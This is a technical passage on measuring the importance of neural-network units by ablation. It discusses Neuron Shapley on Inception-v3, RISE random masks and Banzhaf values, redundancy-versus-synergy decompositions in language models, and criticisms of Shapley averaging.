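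Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for all 17,216 convolutional channels of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Their readout was accuracy, and they ablated a channel by fixing it at its mean. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random order of the channels and a random batch of 128 images.
2. Ablate the channels one after another in that order, and credit each with the drop in accuracy it causes.
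3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, and give the remaining channels no credit for this order.
4. Update each channel's average and its confidence interval, then continue sampling only the channels that might or might not belong in the top 100.

The third step, early truncation, avoids most of the computation. Ablating about 10 percent of the channels at random ruins Inception-v3's performance, so the algorithm can skip more than 90 percent of each order. The fourth step, a bandit rule, stops measuring channels that are clearly inside or outside the top 100 and uses the remaining runs on those near the boundary. In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 channels that classified faces by gender, this rule needed 8.7 percent as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

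For Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou report 3,000 orders, most of which stopped before 1,500 channels had been removed. That is roughly 4.5 million evaluations at most, although they give the total as 45 million. With 128 images in each evaluation, 4.5 million evaluations would process 576 million images. Ablating every channel separately on all 25,000 images they set aside for scoring would process 430 million, so the two approaches require similar amounts of computation. Their calculation took 21 hours on 100 machines.

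They then ablated the highest-scoring channels and measured accuracy on different images.

| Channels ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| 20 chosen at random | No change |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | Chance |

With neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, about twice as many channels had to be removed to bring accuracy down to chance. In tests on four individual classes, such as "zebra" and "carousel", removing the channels with the highest Shapley values also generally did more damage than removing those with the largest single-unit effects. This is evidence that the average contains useful information that single ablations miss.

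Channels outside these 30 also matter. A random tenth of the network is about 1,720 channels and includes, on average, only three of the top 30. Losing those three is unlikely to cause the collapse by itself, since the network kept about half its accuracy without the top ten. The collapse must therefore come largely from the combined loss of many lower-ranked channels.

Negative scores can also be useful because they identify channels that make performance worse. SqueezeNet classified the gender of black women correctly only 54.7 percent of the time on a test set designed to measure bias. Ablating the channels with the most negative scores raised this to 81.9 percent and average accuracy across four groups from 84.9 to 91.7 percent. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for channels in Inception-v3 that an attacker exploits by making tiny changes to an image. Ablating 16 of them reduced the attack's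 success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74 to 67 percent. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew which channels were missing could design a new attack.

### Random masks and Banzhaf values

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, average over joint removals of image regions. They divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with a probability of one half. They then smooth the edges of this mask, shift it by a random amount, darken the hidden regions, and run the classifier. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that keep it:

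importance of pixel p = E[f(masked image) | p is visible].

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise, and the two eyes are in different cells. Occlusion gives both eyes an importance of zero, as described earlier. Random masks distinguish both eyes from the background. The average score is 1 when the left eye is visible, and the same holds for the right, but it is only 0.75 when a given background cell is visible, because both eyes are hidden a quarter of the time.

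If the classifier needed both eyes, the averages would be 0.5 for an eye and 0.25 for the background. The difference would again be 0.25, so these maps can't distinguish redundant evidence from jointly necessary evidence either.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared their method with a 64-pixel sliding square on ImageNet, using the deletion and insertion tests described earlier. Each result is the area under the curve of the class score as the test removes or restores pixels. The number of runs for the sliding square follows from its size and its stride of 8.

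| Network and method | Runs per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sliding square | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| ResNet-50, random masks | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| VGG-16, sliding square | 441 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| VGG-16, random masks | 4,000 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

Random masks did better on every test but used 9 to 18 times as many runs. Some of the maps were still noisy, especially for images with objects of different sizes.

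These maps are closely related to the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to measure voting power. A unit's Banzhaf value is its average effect when every other unit is independently present or absent with equal probability. Before the masks are smoothed and shifted, a cell's importance under random masking is

average score over all masks + half the cell's Banzhaf value.

The first term is the same for every cell, so the two methods rank cells identically.

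The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for two units, but each unit's Banzhaf value shrinks much faster as more redundant units are added. When any one of ten units is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/10. Its Banzhaf value is only 1/512, because it makes a difference in only one of the 512 combinations of the other nine units, the one where all nine are absent. Banzhaf values also need not add up to the total output.

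### Redundancy, synergy and the sign of an interaction

A researcher can tell redundant units from jointly necessary ones by measuring interactions between pairs of units. An interaction is positive when either unit is enough and negative when both are necessary. Some recent papers label these signs the other way around.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated internal features of a model of single cells, two and three at a time. On average, the joint effect was 74 percent of the sum of the single effects for pairs, and 59 percent for triplets from the same biological pathway. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1 percent of 5,000 measurements on triplets, and larger in 0.14 percent. The paper interprets this as redundancy and concludes that the model has no higher-order gates that need several features at once.

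But a gate that needs several features produces a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example a × b, the joint effect is half the sum. If the features could replace one another, the joint effect should be larger than the sum. The results are better evidence that the features' effects overlap, perhaps because they pass through the same later steps, than that one feature can take over when another is lost. A readout that stops rising after heavy damage could produce the same pattern.

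*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same labels for medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, ablating selected attention heads and MLP neurons together had an effect about 24 percent smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which the paper calls redundancy. It declines to interpret the smaller interactions in the other models unless they are replicated. It also warns against relying on percentages, because in one model an interaction of only 0.122 was 68 percent of the expected effect of 0.180.

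The average interaction between two units can also be zero when they interact strongly. If the units are redundant on half the inputs, with an interaction of +1, and jointly necessary on the other half, with an interaction of −1, the average is zero, as it is for two independent units.

Hi-Fi, a method for separating unique, redundant and synergistic contributions, avoids combining them into one number. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) defines the parts in terms of information: how much one variable reveals about a target, given different sets of other variables. The same definitions are easy to apply to ablation. Let Φ(W) be the gain from restoring unit i when only the units in W are present. Then

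unique part U = smallest Φ(W),
redundant part R = Φ(no other units) − U,
synergistic part S = largest Φ(W) − Φ(no other units).

For a unit with one possible partner, this gives:

| Unit | Gain alone | Gain with partner | U | R | S | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes independently | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
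| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four kinds of unit now have different scores. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) adapts this approach to trained models, using sampling and without retraining them. It reports that the method separates redundant backup heads from synergistic pairs of heads in GPT-2 on the names task.

The scores still depend on the starting point. Suppose the output needs unit c and at least one of a and b. Restoring a helps only when c is present and b is absent, so restoring a alone gives a gain of zero. Its scores are U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1, which don't show that b can replace it. Most units in a deep network also give no gain when restored alone, because they can do nothing useful when the rest of the network is missing. A researcher can reduce this problem by studying a small group of units and leaving the rest of the network intact.

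The smallest and largest gains are also hard to estimate. Each unit has 2^(n−1) sets to consider, so *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* describes a greedy search that adds one variable at a time and tests each step for statistical significance. Without such tests, the largest of many noisy measurements would usually be too high and the smallest too low.

### Searching for groups in language models

*Hedonic Neurons* looks for groups of MLP neurons whose joint ablation has a non-additive effect. It uses the idea of hedonic games, in which players form groups according to whom they prefer to join. A neuron's "preferences" are scores for its synergy with particular other neurons. In versions of LLaMA, Mistral and Pythia fine-tuned to output a single score, the resulting groups had consistently higher synergy than groups found by clustering.

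Another approach estimates synergy from activity and uses ablation only as a check. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) studies four open models and ranks their attention heads, or experts in the case of one model, by how synergistic rather than redundant their activity is. Ablating the most synergistic units first did more damage than ablating units in random order. Perturbing the most synergistic 25 percent of heads also did more damage than perturbing random heads or the most redundant ones.

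This is good evidence that the ranking finds important components, but not that their ablation effects interact. Units can be redundant in activity but not in function, like the two neurons in the earlier example, which were always equally active but had outgoing weights of 51 and −49. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that the ranking uses only pairs of units, because decomposing all their interactions is intractable. The ranking can therefore miss effects that appear only when three or more units combine.

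### Objections to averaging

The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for every subset, which takes about a million runs for 20 units and doubles with each unit added. Sampling makes the calculation possible, but the errors are large relative to diluted scores. With 1,000 interchangeable units, each unit gets credit in only one removal order in 1,000, so estimating its value to within about 10 percent would take around 100,000 orders.

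It is easier to tell such a redundant unit from an idle one. Without measurement noise, 3,000 removal orders would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the redundant unit receive credit at least once. A bandit rule designed to find only the top 100 units might stop measuring it before then.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises deeper objections about input features, several of which also apply to units. One is that most of the combinations are off-distribution. If a model's third input is always the product of the first two, replacing only one of the three creates an impossible case. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so their Shapley explanations looked fair.

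Kumar and colleagues see problems with both ways of filling in missing inputs. Ignoring the remaining inputs can produce impossible cases. Choosing values that fit them avoids this, but it requires modeling how the inputs are related, and it can give credit to an input that the model ignores, just because that input predicts one the model uses.

This objection applies less to Neuron Shapley than the full formula suggests, because truncation skips the runs in which most channels are missing. Even so, networks aren't normally trained with even a twentieth of their channels missing. Ghorbani and Zou also trained a SqueezeNet with half its channels randomly switched off at each step. Removing high-scoring channels harmed this network less, but removing the top 30 still ruined its performance. Unfamiliar activations are therefore probably not the only reason that a few channels are critical.

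Kumar and colleagues also question whether the average is what people want to know. Each term compares a set of features with the same set plus one more, and people usually care about only a few of these comparisons. In an example they quote from Miller's 2019 review of how people explain things, a beetle grows long wings if it develops at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. The temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, because neither mutation is necessary.

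For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Even if it is right to rank the temperature first, you can't tell from a score of 1/6 whether a mutation makes a small contribution of its own or could produce the whole effect in place of the other mutation.

The scores also depend on what counts as a separate part. If we treat "has a mutation" as one feature, it and the temperature each score 1/2. Splitting that feature into two interchangeable ones raises the temperature's score to 2/3, although the biology is the same. Kumar and colleagues show that duplicated inputs can have this effect, and duplicated neurons can too. For ablation, the change is partly justified, because either copy can now fail on its own without consequence, while the unduplicated part can't. Even so, a neuron's score can rise because of duplication elsewhere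 in the network.

### Testing a chosen group

A researcher who already suspects a group of units can test it by ablating the group, then restoring it and ablating everything else. This takes two runs per prompt beyond the original. With 1,000 interchangeable units, ablating them all would show that the group is necessary, and keeping any single member while ablating everything else would show that that member alone is sufficient, even though each has a Shapley value of only 0.001.

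The drawback is that someone has to propose the group. Shapley values can help with that, as in Ghorbani and Zou's experiment, which ablated the top 30 channels to test whether the network needed them. They didn't report the matching test of sufficiency, which would keep only those channels, and 30 channels out of 17,216 would almost certainly fail it.

| Procedure | Question |
|---|---|
| Ablate one unit | Does the intact network depend on this unit? |
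| Restore one unit after ablating a group | Can this unit support the output without the others in the group? |
| Shapley value | How much does this unit add on average, over all orders of restoration? |
| Banzhaf value or random masks | How much does this part add when each other part has an even chance of being present? |
| Pairwise interaction | Does the effect of one unit depend on the other? |
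| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts | How far does this unit's contribution rise or fall as others join it? |
| Ablate a chosen group | Does the output need at least some of this group? |
| Keep only a chosen group | Is this group enough? |

For a small group, a researcher can answer nearly all of these questions with one set of runs. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of their six "an" neurons, which is enough to calculate exact Shapley values, Banzhaf values and every interaction within the group under the conditions of that test. The full set of outputs also shows which neurons can replace which others, so there is little reason to keep only the averages. For larger groups, conditional co-ablation is a compromise that takes less computation, because it compares each unit's effect before and after one chosen removal.
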